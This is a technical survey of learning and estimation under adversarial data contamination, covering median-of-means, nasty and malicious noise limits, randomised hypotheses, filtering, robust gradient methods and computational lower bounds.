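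The estimate is only about as accurate as the average of one clean block. If the clean losses have standard deviation σ, a block of 40 gives an error of about σ/√40, or 0.16σ. At constant η the blocks cannot grow with the sample, so the error levels off at order σ√η. Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020) make this point in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*. For clean data with thin tails, their error bound is a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n) at any fixed η below one half. This bound holds only for δ so small that log(1/δ) exceeds 8ηn, so it cannot fall below order √η, even as n grows. If the number of outliers grows more slowly than n, the blocks can grow and the error goes to zero.

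de Juan and Mazuelas worked out in 2025 when median-of-means is as good as any estimator of a mean under strong contamination. With K equal to the larger of a multiple of log(2/δ) and slightly more than 2ηn, its error is at most a constant times

σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √η)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for η up to 0.4. This is optimal if the learner knows only that the variance is finite. The same choice of K is also optimal for some distributions with infinite variance. But it gives an error of order √η even on normal data, where the plain median achieves η.

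When the tails are thin, smaller blocks reduce the error, but only up to a point. In blocks of size m, the adversary can spoil a share ηm of the block averages. These averages have standard deviation σ/√m, so the median moves by about ησ√m, which grows with block size. If the distribution is skewed, the median of the block averages also differs from the mean by about σ/m, which shrinks with block size. The two errors are equal at m = η^(−2/3), where both are of order ση^(2/3). At η = 0.001, this gives blocks of 100 and an error of about 0.01σ, compared with 0.03σ for the √η rate. De Juan and Mazuelas proved that for some skewed distributions no number of blocks does better. Symmetric distributions do not have the second error, so the blocks can stay small.

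| Clean distribution | Number of blocks | Contamination error of median-of-means | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | just over 2ηn | √η | √η |
| Finite moment of order 1 + r only, with 0 < r < 1 | just over 2ηn | η^(r/(1 + r)) | η^(r/(1 + r)) |
| Tails at least as thin as exponential | η^(2/3)·n | η^(2/3) | η log(1/η) |
| Symmetric, well behaved near the centre | a constant share of n | η | η |

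Lecué and colleagues learn a rule by choosing the hypothesis with the smallest median-of-means loss instead of the smallest average loss. In the hinge-loss example, three blocks are enough because the outlier falls in only one, and t = 1 has zero loss in the other two. Lecué and colleagues prove that this method attains the standard rate for ERM when the losses have finite variance and there are few enough outliers. Their practical algorithm re-divides the data at random at every step, finds the block with the median loss and takes a gradient step on that block alone. Examples that rarely land in the median block are probably outliers. Predictions are best with about twice as many blocks as outliers, but using more blocks makes the outliers easier to detect.

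A trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest losses for each hypothesis and averages the rest, can achieve a smaller contamination error. Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, proved that its errors are small for all functions in a class at once. The contamination term has the same optimal order as for a single mean, and the learner does not need to know which moments are finite. The theorem's constants are in the hundreds, so it establishes the rate but does not give a usable error bar. In their simulations, linear regression based on trimmed means often did better than both least squares and median-of-means.

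Some newer uniform bounds for median-of-means cover only clean data. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025), for example, handles problems such as k-means clustering with unbounded inputs, but not adversarial contamination.

### Correctly labelled examples that do harm

The damage in the 2η bound comes from adding false examples and removing genuine ones. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, studied an adversary that can do neither. It sees n clean examples and can add any number of others, provided it labels them correctly. The learner receives all the examples in random order, and some rule in the class labels every example correctly. This "monotone" adversary appears to give the learner extra information.

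ERM copes well. Any hypothesis that fits the whole collection also fits the n clean examples, which are still independent draws from the clean distribution. The textbook bound therefore applies unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

100 · (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n,

however many examples the adversary adds. On clean data, the best algorithms achieve an expected error of order d/n, without the factor log(n/d). For some classes ERM cannot avoid this factor even when there is no adversary.

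The one-inclusion graph algorithm does avoid it on clean data. It takes the training inputs together with the test input and lists every way the class can label them. It draws an edge between any two labellings that differ on exactly one input, then directs the edges to minimise the largest number leaving any one labelling. That number is never more than d. If the training labels leave both labels possible for the test input, an edge joins the two corresponding labellings, and the algorithm predicts the test input's label in the labelling the edge points to.

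The proof relies on exchangeability. If we hold out each of n + 1 clean inputs in turn, the graph stays the same, and the algorithm errs on a held-out input only if the corresponding edge points away from the true labelling. At most d edges do. The test input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

Larsen and colleagues' counterexample can be explained with films. A catalogue contains 2n original films, each with a sequel. The hypothesis class contains one hypothesis that a viewer likes everything and, for each original, one that the viewer dislikes only that film and its sequel. Its VC dimension is 1. The viewer actually likes everything, and the clean reviews and the test cover only original films.

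Without an adversary, the true labelling has an edge for each film that appears once among the training and test inputs, because disliking that film changes one label. At most one of these edges may point away from the truth, so the algorithm is nearly always right. Suppose the adversary adds a correct, favourable review of the sequel to every film in the sample. Disliking a reviewed film then changes at least two labels, which removes its edge. The sequel to an unreviewed test film is absent, so that film's edge is the only one left. The algorithm may point this edge either way, and if it chooses at random it is wrong half the time. At least half of the catalogue is unreviewed, so the expected error is at least 1/4 for every sufficiently large n.

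The added reviews reveal which films were in the training sample, because only the test film lacks its sequel, and this destroys exchangeability. An oblivious monotone adversary cannot do this, since it chooses the extra examples before the clean ones are drawn. Given those examples, the n clean inputs and the test input are still exchangeable, so the same counting argument bounds the expected error by d/(n + 1), however many examples the adversary adds.

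Majority-vote learners, which include bagging, degrade less. They run ERM on several parts of the sample and let the resulting hypotheses vote. On clean data their error is of order d/n, because hypotheses trained on separate data are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The monotone adversary can make those mistakes coincide. Larsen and colleagues construct a class with about n/log(n/d) ordinary inputs, so that d of them are probably missing from the sample. The adversary adds a few copies of a special input that identifies these d, and any run of ERM that receives a copy may choose a hypothesis that is wrong on exactly those d inputs. If each run uses a constant share of the data, a constant number of copies is enough to reach a majority of the runs. The error then rises to order d log(n/d)/n, the same as for ERM alone. The extra factor, log(n/d), is about 11.5 for a million examples and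 d = 10.

The optimal rate for binary classes under a monotone adversary is open. It lies between d/n, the lower bound for clean data, and d log(n/d)/n, which ERM achieves. The known counterexamples do not settle the question, because each defeats a particular kind of algorithm, and a simple majority vote over every hypothesis in the class makes no errors on any of them. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling method for handling adaptive adversaries does not help either. In the version that Blanc and colleagues use, a learner that needs n examples against the oblivious adversary needs order n⁴ against the adaptive one, and this increase is much larger than the logarithmic factor in question. Larsen and colleagues suggest starting with a constant number of added examples, where the optimal rate is also unknown. With more than two labels, it is not known whether the error can always go to zero.

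### Choosing among models on contaminated data

A common way to make a learner more reliable is to run it several times on separate data and keep the hypothesis that does best on a held-out set. If each run on clean data succeeds with probability one half, ten runs give a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and testing on the held-out set then identifies a good hypothesis.

A nasty adversary can defeat both parts of this argument. It sees all the data before the learner splits it, so it can make the runs fail together. It can also encode information about the held-out set in the corrupted training examples, so that a bad hypothesis looks good on that set.

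Blanc and colleagues constructed an example of the second problem in which every corrupted example has the correct label. The true rule gives all inputs the same label. The domain has 100 times as many ordinary inputs as the sample has examples, plus special inputs that each encode a set of ordinary ones. The learner normally returns the true rule, but with probability about ε it instead looks for a special input in its training data and returns a hypothesis that is right on the set encoded there and wrong everywhere else. The adversary replaces some examples with copies of the special input that encodes the entire clean sample, including the held-out part. Hypotheses produced this way are perfect on the held-out set, but their true error is at least 99%. The selection step cannot distinguish them from the good hypotheses, so it picks a bad one with probability about ε, regardless of the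 number of runs or the size of the held-out set.

This learner is artificial, and its hypotheses can memorise an entire data set. If every candidate comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the size of the held-out set, the basic bound also applies to the selection step. Then, even if the candidates depend on the held-out set, the chosen hypothesis is worse than the best candidate by at most 2η + 2Δ, where η and Δ now refer to that set. Another solution is to use a clean held-out set that the adversary has never seen.

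For learners in general, Blanc and colleagues drop the selection step. Their procedure shuffles the data, divides them into k groups and runs the learner on each group. For each new input, it then picks one of the k hypotheses at random and uses its prediction. The resulting error is the average of the k errors. If the original learner has expected error ε under nasty noise, this average is at most

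ε + √(4.5 · ln(2/δ) / k)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof must handle dependence between the groups. After the shuffle, the clean versions of the groups are independent, and so are the numbers of corrupted examples in them. The adversary controls only how these match up, for example by concentrating corruption in the groups where it does most damage. Suppose the adversary could push the average error above the bound with probability δ. Then a group picked at random from such an outcome would look almost like an ordinary sample with an ordinary number of corruptions. An adversary facing a single run could imitate such a group and push the expected error above ε, which contradicts the assumption about the learner.

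This takes many more runs than selection on clean data. By the formula, getting within 0.05 of ε with 99.9% confidence takes about 13,700 runs. The procedure also cannot improve on the learner's average performance. If half the runs produce excellent hypotheses and half produce useless ones, the result is reliably mediocre, whereas selection on a trustworthy held-out set would have found an excellent one.

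## What is the smallest error a classifier can guarantee?

When some rule in the class is exactly right, ERM has error at most about 2η under nasty noise and η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, given enough data. At η = 0.1, these bounds are 0.2 and 0.111. No method can guarantee less if the learner has to give every input a fixed label. Kearns and Li proved this for malicious noise. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, proved it for nasty noise and showed that a polynomial number of examples is enough to get arbitrarily close to 2η. A learner that outputs probabilities can do better, and Blanc (2026) determined the exact improvement.

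### Two targets that differ on one film

The target is the rule that is exactly right. Suppose that 20% of genuine reviews are of one popular film, that η = 0.1, and that the site already knows which other films people like. Then only two candidate targets remain, one that predicts "like" for the popular film and one that predicts "dislike".

A nasty adversary changes the verdict in half of the film's reviews. Whichever target is true, favourable reviews of the film now make up 10% of the training set and unfavourable ones another 10%. Whether the site predicts "like" or "dislike", it is wrong on 20% of test examples, which is 2η, if viewers have the opposite opinion. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

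This requires only two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, so the limit applies to almost every class of rules. The adversary changed only labels, so 2η is also the limit under label-only noise.

A malicious adversary cannot choose to remove genuine reviews, so it can hide the correct verdict only for a rarer film, one that accounts for η/(1 − η), or 11.1%, of genuine reviews. Genuine reviews make up 90% of the training set, so this film's genuine reviews make up 10% of it. The adversary adds another 10% with the opposite verdict, and any fixed label for the film is then wrong on 11.1% of test examples under one of the two targets. Kearns and Li called this technique the method of induced distributions. Diochnos (2026) still presents it as the standard way to prove that learning is impossible in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

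### Predicting with probabilities

A randomised hypothesis assigns each input a probability of "like" and makes a fresh random draw for each prediction, answering "like" with that probability. Its error is the probability of a mistake over both the new example and the draw. If it gives the disputed film a probability of one half, it is wrong about the film half the time, whichever target is true. The error falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the nasty example and from 0.111 to 0.056 in the malicious one.

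The site has no more information about the film than before; it has only hedged. Blanc still considers the classical limit unsatisfactory, because the adversary can produce random-looking labels while the learner can output only fixed ones. A weather forecast that gives a probability of rain is more useful than one that gives only a yes or no.

If no input is common, even a fixed rule can achieve the lower error. The learner draws one label for each input in advance and keeps it. Over many rare inputs, the lucky and unlucky draws nearly cancel. Blanc proved that if no input has probability above p, fixing the labels this way adds at most a constant times √(p · ln(1/δ)) to the error, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a catalogue of a million equally popular films and δ = 0.01, the added error is at most about 0.002 times the constant. The classical limits are therefore a problem only when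 some inputs are common.

### The best error against each adversary

*Sample-efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proves that, under malicious noise, no learner can guarantee an error below ½ · η/(1 − η), even with randomised hypotheses. The coin flip achieves this error on the disputed film. To guarantee an error of 0.1, a learner can tolerate at most 9.1% malicious noise with fixed labels and at most 16.7% with random ones.

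They could approach this limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, which lets the learner memorise. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they could guarantee an error of 6/7 · η/(1 − η), or 0.095 at η = 0.1. This also required solving a hard combinatorial problem, and they said that closing the gap did not look easy. Blanc closed it 27 years later and also found the optimal constants for the other adversaries.

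The table gives the limits at η = 0.1 and the order of the sample size at which Blanc's learners come within ε of the randomised limit. The numbers in brackets are for d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Adversary | Best error, fixed labels | Best error, randomised | Sample size | Runs of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 0.111 | ½ · η/(1 − η) = 0.056 | d/ε² (100,000) | 1/ε |
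| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η = 0.2 | 3η/2 = 0.15 | d/ε² (100,000) | 1/ε |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η = 0.2 | η = 0.1 | d/ε² (100,000) | no efficient method known |
| Label-only | 2η = 0.2 | η = 0.1 | d/ε⁴ (1 billion) | 1/ε² |

For malicious noise at a constant η, d/ε² is the right order for the sample size, because Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already proved that it must grow quadratically near the limit. If the learner accepts a slightly worse constant, such as 0.51 instead of ½ in the first row or 1.01η instead of η in the last, the sample needs to grow only like d/ε as ε shrinks, up to logarithmic factors.

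### How the algorithm for malicious noise works

The learner does not know which examples are genuine, so it looks for a hypothesis that would be accurate whichever rule in the class is the target. Blanc reduces this to a condition the learner can check on the corrupted sample. For every rule c in the class, the hypothesis's expected number of mistakes on the examples c fits must be at most half the number of examples c does not fit.

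The target fits every genuine example, so it disagrees with at most the ηn corrupted ones. The condition then allows at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n genuine examples, which is an error rate of ½ · η/(1 − η). Uniform convergence extends this bound to new data. The learner does not need to know η.

Suppose 100 training reviews include 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable reviews of the disputed film. Each candidate target fits 90 of the 100 reviews and not the other 10, so the hypothesis may make 5 mistakes on the 90. Labelling the disputed film by coin flip makes 5 mistakes on average. Giving it a fixed label makes 10 if the other candidate is the target.

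To write the condition as a loss, let the labels be 1 and −1, and let h(x), between −1 and 1, be the average label that the hypothesis gives to x. The loss for a rule c on an example (x, y) is

c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y.

If c fits the example, the loss is 2 − 2h(x)y, which is four times the probability that h misclassifies it. Otherwise, the loss is −2. The average loss is therefore zero or less exactly when the condition holds for c. For a fixed c, the loss is linear in h, so the loss of a mixture of hypotheses is the average of their losses.

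The remaining step is to show that a single hypothesis can satisfy the condition for every c at once. Blanc applies von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which one player picks a hypothesis to minimise the loss and an opponent picks a rule c to maximise it. If the first player can always keep the average loss at zero or below when it knows the probabilities with which the opponent picks each rule, then some mixture of hypotheses has a loss of at most zero against every rule. So it is enough to solve the easier problem in which the target comes from a known distribution μ over the class.

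Let t be the average of c(x) when c comes from μ. For example, t = 0.5 if rules with a total probability of 75% predict "like" for the film x. Replacing c(x) by t in the loss and checking both possible labels shows that h(x) = g(t) works for any function g with

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

At t = 0.5, g must be at least 0.667, so the hypothesis has to predict "like" with probability at least 83%. Drawing one rule from μ and using its label gives only 75%. A majority vote among several independent draws predicts the more popular label more often.

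The number of votes depends on the slope of g at t = 0, which the two bounds force to be exactly 2. A single draw has slope 1, a majority of three has 1.5, a majority of five has 1.875 and a majority of seven has 2.1875. Blanc's hypothesis therefore takes a majority of seven with probability 16/19 and a single draw with probability 3/19. This mixture has slope 2 and satisfies both bounds for every t. At t = 0.5 it predicts "like" about 90% of the time. Majorities of seven rules form a class whose VC dimension is at most a constant times d, so the sample size stays proportional to d.

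The minimax theorem shows that a suitable mixture exists but does not find it. For that, the learner uses an ERM oracle, a subroutine that runs ERM on any data set it receives. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with all of μ on an arbitrary rule.
2. Form the hypothesis from μ, and weight each training example from 1, if the hypothesis is certain and right, to 3, if it is certain and wrong.
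3. Use the oracle to find the rule that best fits the weighted examples. This is the rule for which the loss is largest.
4. Stop if that loss is at most ε. Otherwise move part of μ to this rule (two thirds in the first round, a half in the second, two fifths in the third and so on) and return to step 2.

The algorithm stops after order 1/ε rounds. Blanc proved this by showing that the algorithm is a case of Frank-Wolfe, a standard method from 1956 for minimising convex functions.

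### Why mixtures of the original rules fall short

ERM achieves the best fixed-label error with a hypothesis from the class. Choosing randomly among hypotheses in the class is not always enough to achieve the best randomised error, as Blanc shows with a counterexample of VC dimension 1.

Each of ten rules predicts "like" for a different one of ten films and "dislike" for the other nine. The training set contains only unfavourable reviews, spread evenly over the films, and η = 0.1. Any mixture of the rules gives at least one of them a probability of 0.1 or less. That rule could be the target, with genuine viewers reviewing only the nine films they dislike and the malicious adversary writing all the reviews of the tenth. In that case, the mixture draws a wrong rule with probability at least 0.9, and each wrong rule errs on one of the nine films. The mixture's expected error is therefore at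 least 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, compared with an optimum of 0.056.

A majority vote among three different rules predicts "dislike" for all nine films, which is correct, because no film gets two votes for "like". With the same training set, mixtures also miss the optimum under label-only noise, where the viewers do review the film they like and the adversary reverses those verdicts. The mixture's error is at least 0.18, while the optimum is 0.1.

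### Why label-only noise needs a different learner

Under label-only noise, where all the inputs are genuine, the learner can instead require that, for every rule c, the hypothesis disagree with c on no more examples, in expectation, than the training labels do. The training labels disagree with the target on at most about ηn examples, so the error is at most about η. In the minimax step, the hypothesis now has to follow the majority under μ at every input, however narrow that majority is. Seven votes are too few to identify a narrow majority reliably, so Blanc uses order 1/ε² votes, which raises the sample size to d/ε⁴. Blanc gives no lower bound showing that this many examples are necessary.

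This condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a requirement from research on algorithmic fairness. A hypothesis is multiaccurate if the average of c(x)(y − h(x)) is close to zero or below for every c in a class. If the class contains functions that pick out groups of people, a multiaccurate hypothesis makes predictions that are right on average within each group. Blanc also showed how to turn some multiaccurate predictors into optimal learners for malicious noise, though this takes more data and more runs of ERM. These predictors must also be calibrated. For example, of the films given a 70% chance of "like", 70% must have that label.

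The two conditions can conflict. Suppose 30% of the training reviews are of one film, two thirds of them favourable. There are at least two ways in which this could have come about:

- Viewers like the film, and a malicious adversary with η = 0.1 wrote the unfavourable reviews. The film's share of genuine reviews is then 22.2%. To achieve the optimal error of 0.056, the hypothesis must predict "like" with probability at least 3/4.
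- Viewers dislike the film, and a label-only adversary with η = 0.2 reversed two thirds of the verdicts. To achieve the optimal error of 0.2, the hypothesis must predict "like" with probability at most 2/3.

No learner can do both, even with unlimited data. The two cases have different values of η, so the argument applies to learners that do not know η. Blanc's malicious-noise learner is a reasonable compromise, since its 3η/2 guarantee against nasty noise also covers label-only noise. It improves on every fixed-label guarantee against all three adversaries.

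### What it is worth to know the input distribution

Under nasty noise, the same learner makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the genuine examples that remain. Like ERM, it may also be wrong on the ηn examples that the adversary removed, so its expected error is at most 3η/2. Blanc and colleagues had shown that any learner with error τ under malicious noise can be converted into one with error about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, which is also 3η/2 when τ is the optimal randomised error. They asked whether randomised hypotheses could reduce the extra η, and Blanc's lower bound shows that in general they cannot.

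The lower bound needs two popular films. Suppose η = 0.1, films A and B each account for 10% of genuine reviews, and the rest are spread over thousands of obscure films. The adversary replaces all the genuine reviews of A with a few false ones, about as many as an obscure film has. It uses the rest of its share to add false reviews of B until the verdicts on B are evenly split.

The learner can do no better than guess at random on B, which adds 0.05 to its error. Film A now looks like any obscure film with consistent reviews. The learner cannot discount those reviews without also discounting the reviews of every obscure film, so it gets A wrong, which adds another 0.1. The total error is 0.15, or 3η/2.

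A total variation adversary can carry out this attack, so seeing the sample first gives the adversary no advantage here. The exact bound is 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d, so better guarantees may be possible for classes of small VC dimension. At η = 1/3, the bound for rich classes reaches one half, the error of random guessing.

Now suppose the site has viewing logs that the attacker cannot alter. A accounts for 10% of viewing in these logs, so the site can tell that most of A's reviews are missing. It can then flip a coin for A as well as B, and its error falls to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which equals η.

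To do this in general, the learner works out for each rule c how much corruption the adversary must have committed if c were the target. It picks a set F of inputs and calculates

(share of training examples that c does not fit or whose input is in F) − (probability of F under the true input distribution).

On a clean sample labelled by c, the difference would be close to zero, and each corrupted example can raise it by at most 1/n. A difference of 0.1 therefore means the adversary corrupted at least about 10% of the sample. In the example, film B makes up 20% of the training reviews but 10% of viewing. Taking F to be film B therefore gives a difference of 0.1, whatever viewers think of A and B.

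For each c, the learner takes the largest difference it can find over a family of sets simple enough for uniform convergence. Blanc's version also allows an input to belong to F with some probability. The learner then looks for a hypothesis whose disagreement with every c is no larger than the corruption that c implies. Blanc again uses the minimax theorem to show that such a hypothesis exists, up to an error of ε. The true target implies corruption of at most about η, so the hypothesis has error at most about η.

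Instead of a complete description of the input distribution, the learner can use a sample of about d/ε⁴ unlabelled inputs that the attacker has not tampered with. Such a sample lowers the best achievable error.

Finding this hypothesis may require a brute-force search. With an ERM oracle, the malicious-noise learner efficiently achieves an error of 3η/2, and it is open whether any algorithm can reach η with only that oracle. Blanc's other efficient learners all improve on plain ERM, but ERM does not use the input distribution, and it is unclear what simple method could replace it as a starting point.

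## What does it cost to require a fast algorithm?

Several of the guarantees so far are for methods that are too slow to use. In one dimension, the median reaches the error floor and takes almost no computing time. In d dimensions, the estimate has to be right in every direction at once. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a direct approach, which is to take the median along each of a dense set of directions, then combine the medians with a linear program. The error is of the optimal order, η, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. With 2^d directions, for example, 100 dimensions would take about 10^30 medians.

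The coordinate-wise median is fast, but its error can grow to order η√d, as in the earlier example with 100 dimensions. The same is true of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Each data point pulls the estimate towards itself with equal strength. If the adversary puts all its points far away in one direction, their pulls add up, while those of the surrounding clean points nearly cancel. Clean points are about √d away, so when the estimate moves by r, each clean point pulls it back by only about r/√d on average. The pulls balance at r ≈ η√d/(1 − η), which is 0.53 for η = 0.05 and d = 100.

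### Filtering

Removing the points farthest from the centre does not solve the problem. Suppose the clean data are normal with variance 1 in each of 100 directions, so a typical clean point is about √100 = 10 away from the mean. An adversary can move the mean by 0.5 by placing 5% of the points 10 standard deviations away in a single direction, and these points will be about as far from the centre as typical clean points.

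The learner can detect the adversary's points because they all lie in the same direction from the clean data. Along that direction, the separation between the two groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance, which would be 1 for clean data. If the adversary instead scattered its points in random directions, there would be no such excess, but their effects on the mean would mostly cancel. The learner therefore only needs to find outliers that shift the mean in a common direction.

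Filtering does this as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would give, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, find a distance along that direction beyond which there are several times as many points as clean data would put there. Remove those points and return to step 1.

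In the example, the outliers lie 9.5 from the contaminated mean along the suspicious direction. Almost no clean points lie that far out, so one round removes the outliers. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) leaves the variance threshold and the tail bound adjustable, so the same method works under different assumptions about the clean data.

Stopping at step 3 is safe because outliers cannot move the mean far without adding variance. If a share η of the points moves the mean by s in some direction, those points must lie about s/η away in that direction on average, which adds at least about η(s/η)² = s²/η to the variance. An excess variance of at most λ therefore limits the shift to about √(ηλ). For η = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, the limit is 0.1. The learner can check the excess variance without knowing which points are outliers.

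A nasty adversary can also delete clean points. Deleting the highest 5% of a standard normal sample along one direction shifts the mean by about 0.11 and lowers the variance, which helps to hide outliers. The proof therefore requires the clean sample to be stable, which means that whichever ηn points the adversary deletes, the mean of the rest stays within some δ of the true mean in every direction, and the variance stays within δ²/η of 1. Normal samples satisfy this with δ of order η√log(1/η) once n reaches order d/η², or 40,000 for d = 100 and η = 0.05, ignoring constants. The final error is of order δ.

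Step 4 usually removes some clean points too. For normal data, Diakonikolas and Kane show how to choose the cut-off so that fewer than a third of the removed points are clean. The data contain at most ηn outliers, so the filter discards at most about ηn/2 clean points in total.

If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, it has no tail bound for choosing a cut-off, but a randomised filter still works. The filter scores each of the ηn most extreme points by its squared distance from the mean along the suspicious direction, then removes each with probability proportional to its score. While the variance is too large, outliers account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes on average at least as many outliers as clean points. With probability at least 2/3, the number of clean points removed stays of order ηn throughout.

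| Assumption about the clean data | Error of filtering | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Known covariance, tails no heavier than normal | η√log(1/η) | d/η² |
| Covariance at most σ² in every direction | σ√η | d/η, up to logarithms |

Both results hold for η below some small constant, and neither error grows with the dimension. The second error is the best possible under its assumption. For exactly normal data the best possible error is η, so filtering's error is larger by a factor of √log(1/η), which is 1.7 at η = 5% and 2.6 at η = 0.1%, ignoring constants. Filtering also requires a rough value for the variance of the clean data, because otherwise it cannot detect excess variance.

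### From means to regression and classification

Most learning methods adjust a vector of parameters to reduce a loss. Gradient descent does this in small steps, each against the gradient, the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. This gradient is the mean of the gradients for each training example, so a robust mean estimator can replace the ordinary average.

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, worked out when this succeeds. Write θ for the current parameters and θ* for the best ones, and suppose that the estimated gradient is wrong by at most

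α‖θ − θ*‖ + β.

The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If α is smaller than that amount, each step shrinks the distance to θ* by a constant factor until the distance reaches a level proportional to β.

For linear regression under Huber contamination, the method's error with unlimited data is of order σ√(η log d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This requires the covariates to have finite eighth moments and the noise to have finite fourth moments. The method tolerates η up to order 1/log d, and less if the covariates vary much more in some directions than in others. Logistic regression has the same √(η log d) rate if the parameters are restricted to a bounded region. The logarithm comes from the mean estimator of Lai, Rao and Vempala, which averages the data in the low-variance directions and repeats the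 procedure on the remaining directions, halving the dimension each time.

A simpler method for standard normal covariates would be to estimate the mean of xy robustly, since that mean equals the coefficient vector. But xy varies widely when the coefficients are large, which makes outliers harder to recognise. With 100 coefficients all equal to 1, the bound for this method is about 14 times as large as for coefficients near zero. Using gradients avoids this problem because most of their variation disappears as θ approaches θ*.

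In simulations with 10% contamination, the errors of least squares, the Huber loss and several other methods grew with the dimension, but the error of robust gradient descent did not. In a classification test, ordinary logistic regression learned the labels almost exactly backwards. Prasad and colleagues also used robust gradient descent to reconstruct photographs of faces partly covered by blocks. Its typical pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best reconstruction possible from the uncovered image. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) uses the same gradient estimator with faster variants of gradient descent.

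Running a robust mean estimator at every step takes a lot of computation. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead runs the ordinary learner to completion, then computes each example's gradient at the learned parameters. It finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes extreme examples and retrains, repeating the process until the filter removes no more examples.

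The main theorem assumes that, at every parameter setting, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in each direction and their average is within σ√η of the true gradient. Sever then finds a point where the true gradient is at most of order σ√η, plus the base learner's own tolerance. For a convex loss on a region of radius r, this limits the excess risk to order rσ√η. If the loss is strongly convex with curvature at least ξ, the limit is ησ²/ξ. A non-convex loss can have a small gradient at a bad solution, so the theorem guarantees much less in that case.

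The resulting guarantees for particular problems are weaker. For the hinge and logistic losses, the excess loss is of order η^(1/4), up to logarithms, with about d/η examples. At η = 0.01, η^(1/4) is 0.32. This guarantee requires that few inputs lie close to any one hyperplane. For least squares, the error in the coefficients is of order √η, but the bound requires on the order of d⁵/η² examples, which is 40 million for d = 10 and η = 0.05.

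Sever did much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Diakonikolas and colleagues used it to train a spam filter on 4,137 emails, to which they added 1% of outliers. The worst attack they found raised the filter's error from 3% to 7.3%, while the worst attacks on six other defences gave errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3% contamination, some attacks raised Sever's error to 13.5%. Some of the outliers were correctly classified at first, and such examples can have zero gradient under the hinge loss, so Sever can miss them. Removing the other outliers changed the classifier and made these detectable, and a third round of filtering reduced the error for these attacks to at most 7.4%.

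The theorem does not cover these experiments. It requires around 500,000 training examples at η = 0.01, ignoring constants, but the email dataset had fewer examples than its 5,116 features. Diakonikolas and colleagues also chose the regularisation setting using uncorrupted data, which a real victim would not have.

### What fast algorithms probably cannot do

Most evidence of a computational barrier in this field concerns statistical-query algorithms. These algorithms use estimates of the average values of chosen functions over the data distribution, without access to individual examples. Each estimate is about as accurate as one computed from a sample of a given size. Filtering and most other known methods for robust estimation fit this description.

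Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that if the adversary can both add and delete data, no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can improve on the η√log(1/η) error for a normal mean by more than a constant factor. Reaching error of order η takes at least d^k queries, where k grows like log(1/η)^(1/4). They also gave an algorithm that reaches order η with an exponent of order √log(1/η).

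The hard cases look exactly like standard normal data in every direction but one. Along that hidden direction the clean mean is not zero, but the adversary adds and deletes points so that the first m moments (the mean, the variance and so on) match those of a standard normal distribution. The learner therefore cannot find the direction from these moments. Trying random directions does not help either, because almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the hidden one. The learner has to examine moments of order m + 1, of which there are about d^(m + 1).

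This attack requires the adversary to delete clean data. Under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add data, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of order η. With unlimited time, the errors under Huber and total variation contamination differ only by a factor of about two for small η, but for fast statistical-query algorithms the ratio between them grows without limit as η shrinks.

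In other problems, fast methods need more data than the optimal method. Suppose at most k of the mean's d coordinates are non-zero. With k = 30 and d = 10,000, the optimal method needs about 280 examples and the fast ones need about 8,300, ignoring constants. Without contamination, a fast method also needs only about 280. The table shows these gaps, omitting constants from the sample sizes, and logarithmic factors unless shown.

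| Task | Possible with unlimited time | Known fast methods | Statistical-query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of normal data, with deletion | error η | error η√log(1/η) | error η√log(1/η) |
| Mean with k non-zero coordinates | k log d examples | k² log d examples | nearly k² examples |
| Covariance matrix, to constant accuracy in every direction | d examples | d² examples | nearly d² examples |
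| Noiseless regression, oblivious outliers | d/(1 − η) examples | d/(1 − η)² examples | √d/(1 − η)² examples |

The last row comes from the 2025 work of Diakonikolas and colleagues on regression in which every uncorrupted response is exactly x·β. If the covariates are normal and the outliers are independent of them, any coefficient vector that fits d + 1 examples exactly must be β. About d/(1 − η) examples are enough to include d + 1 clean ones, but finding β by trying every set of d examples takes exponential time.

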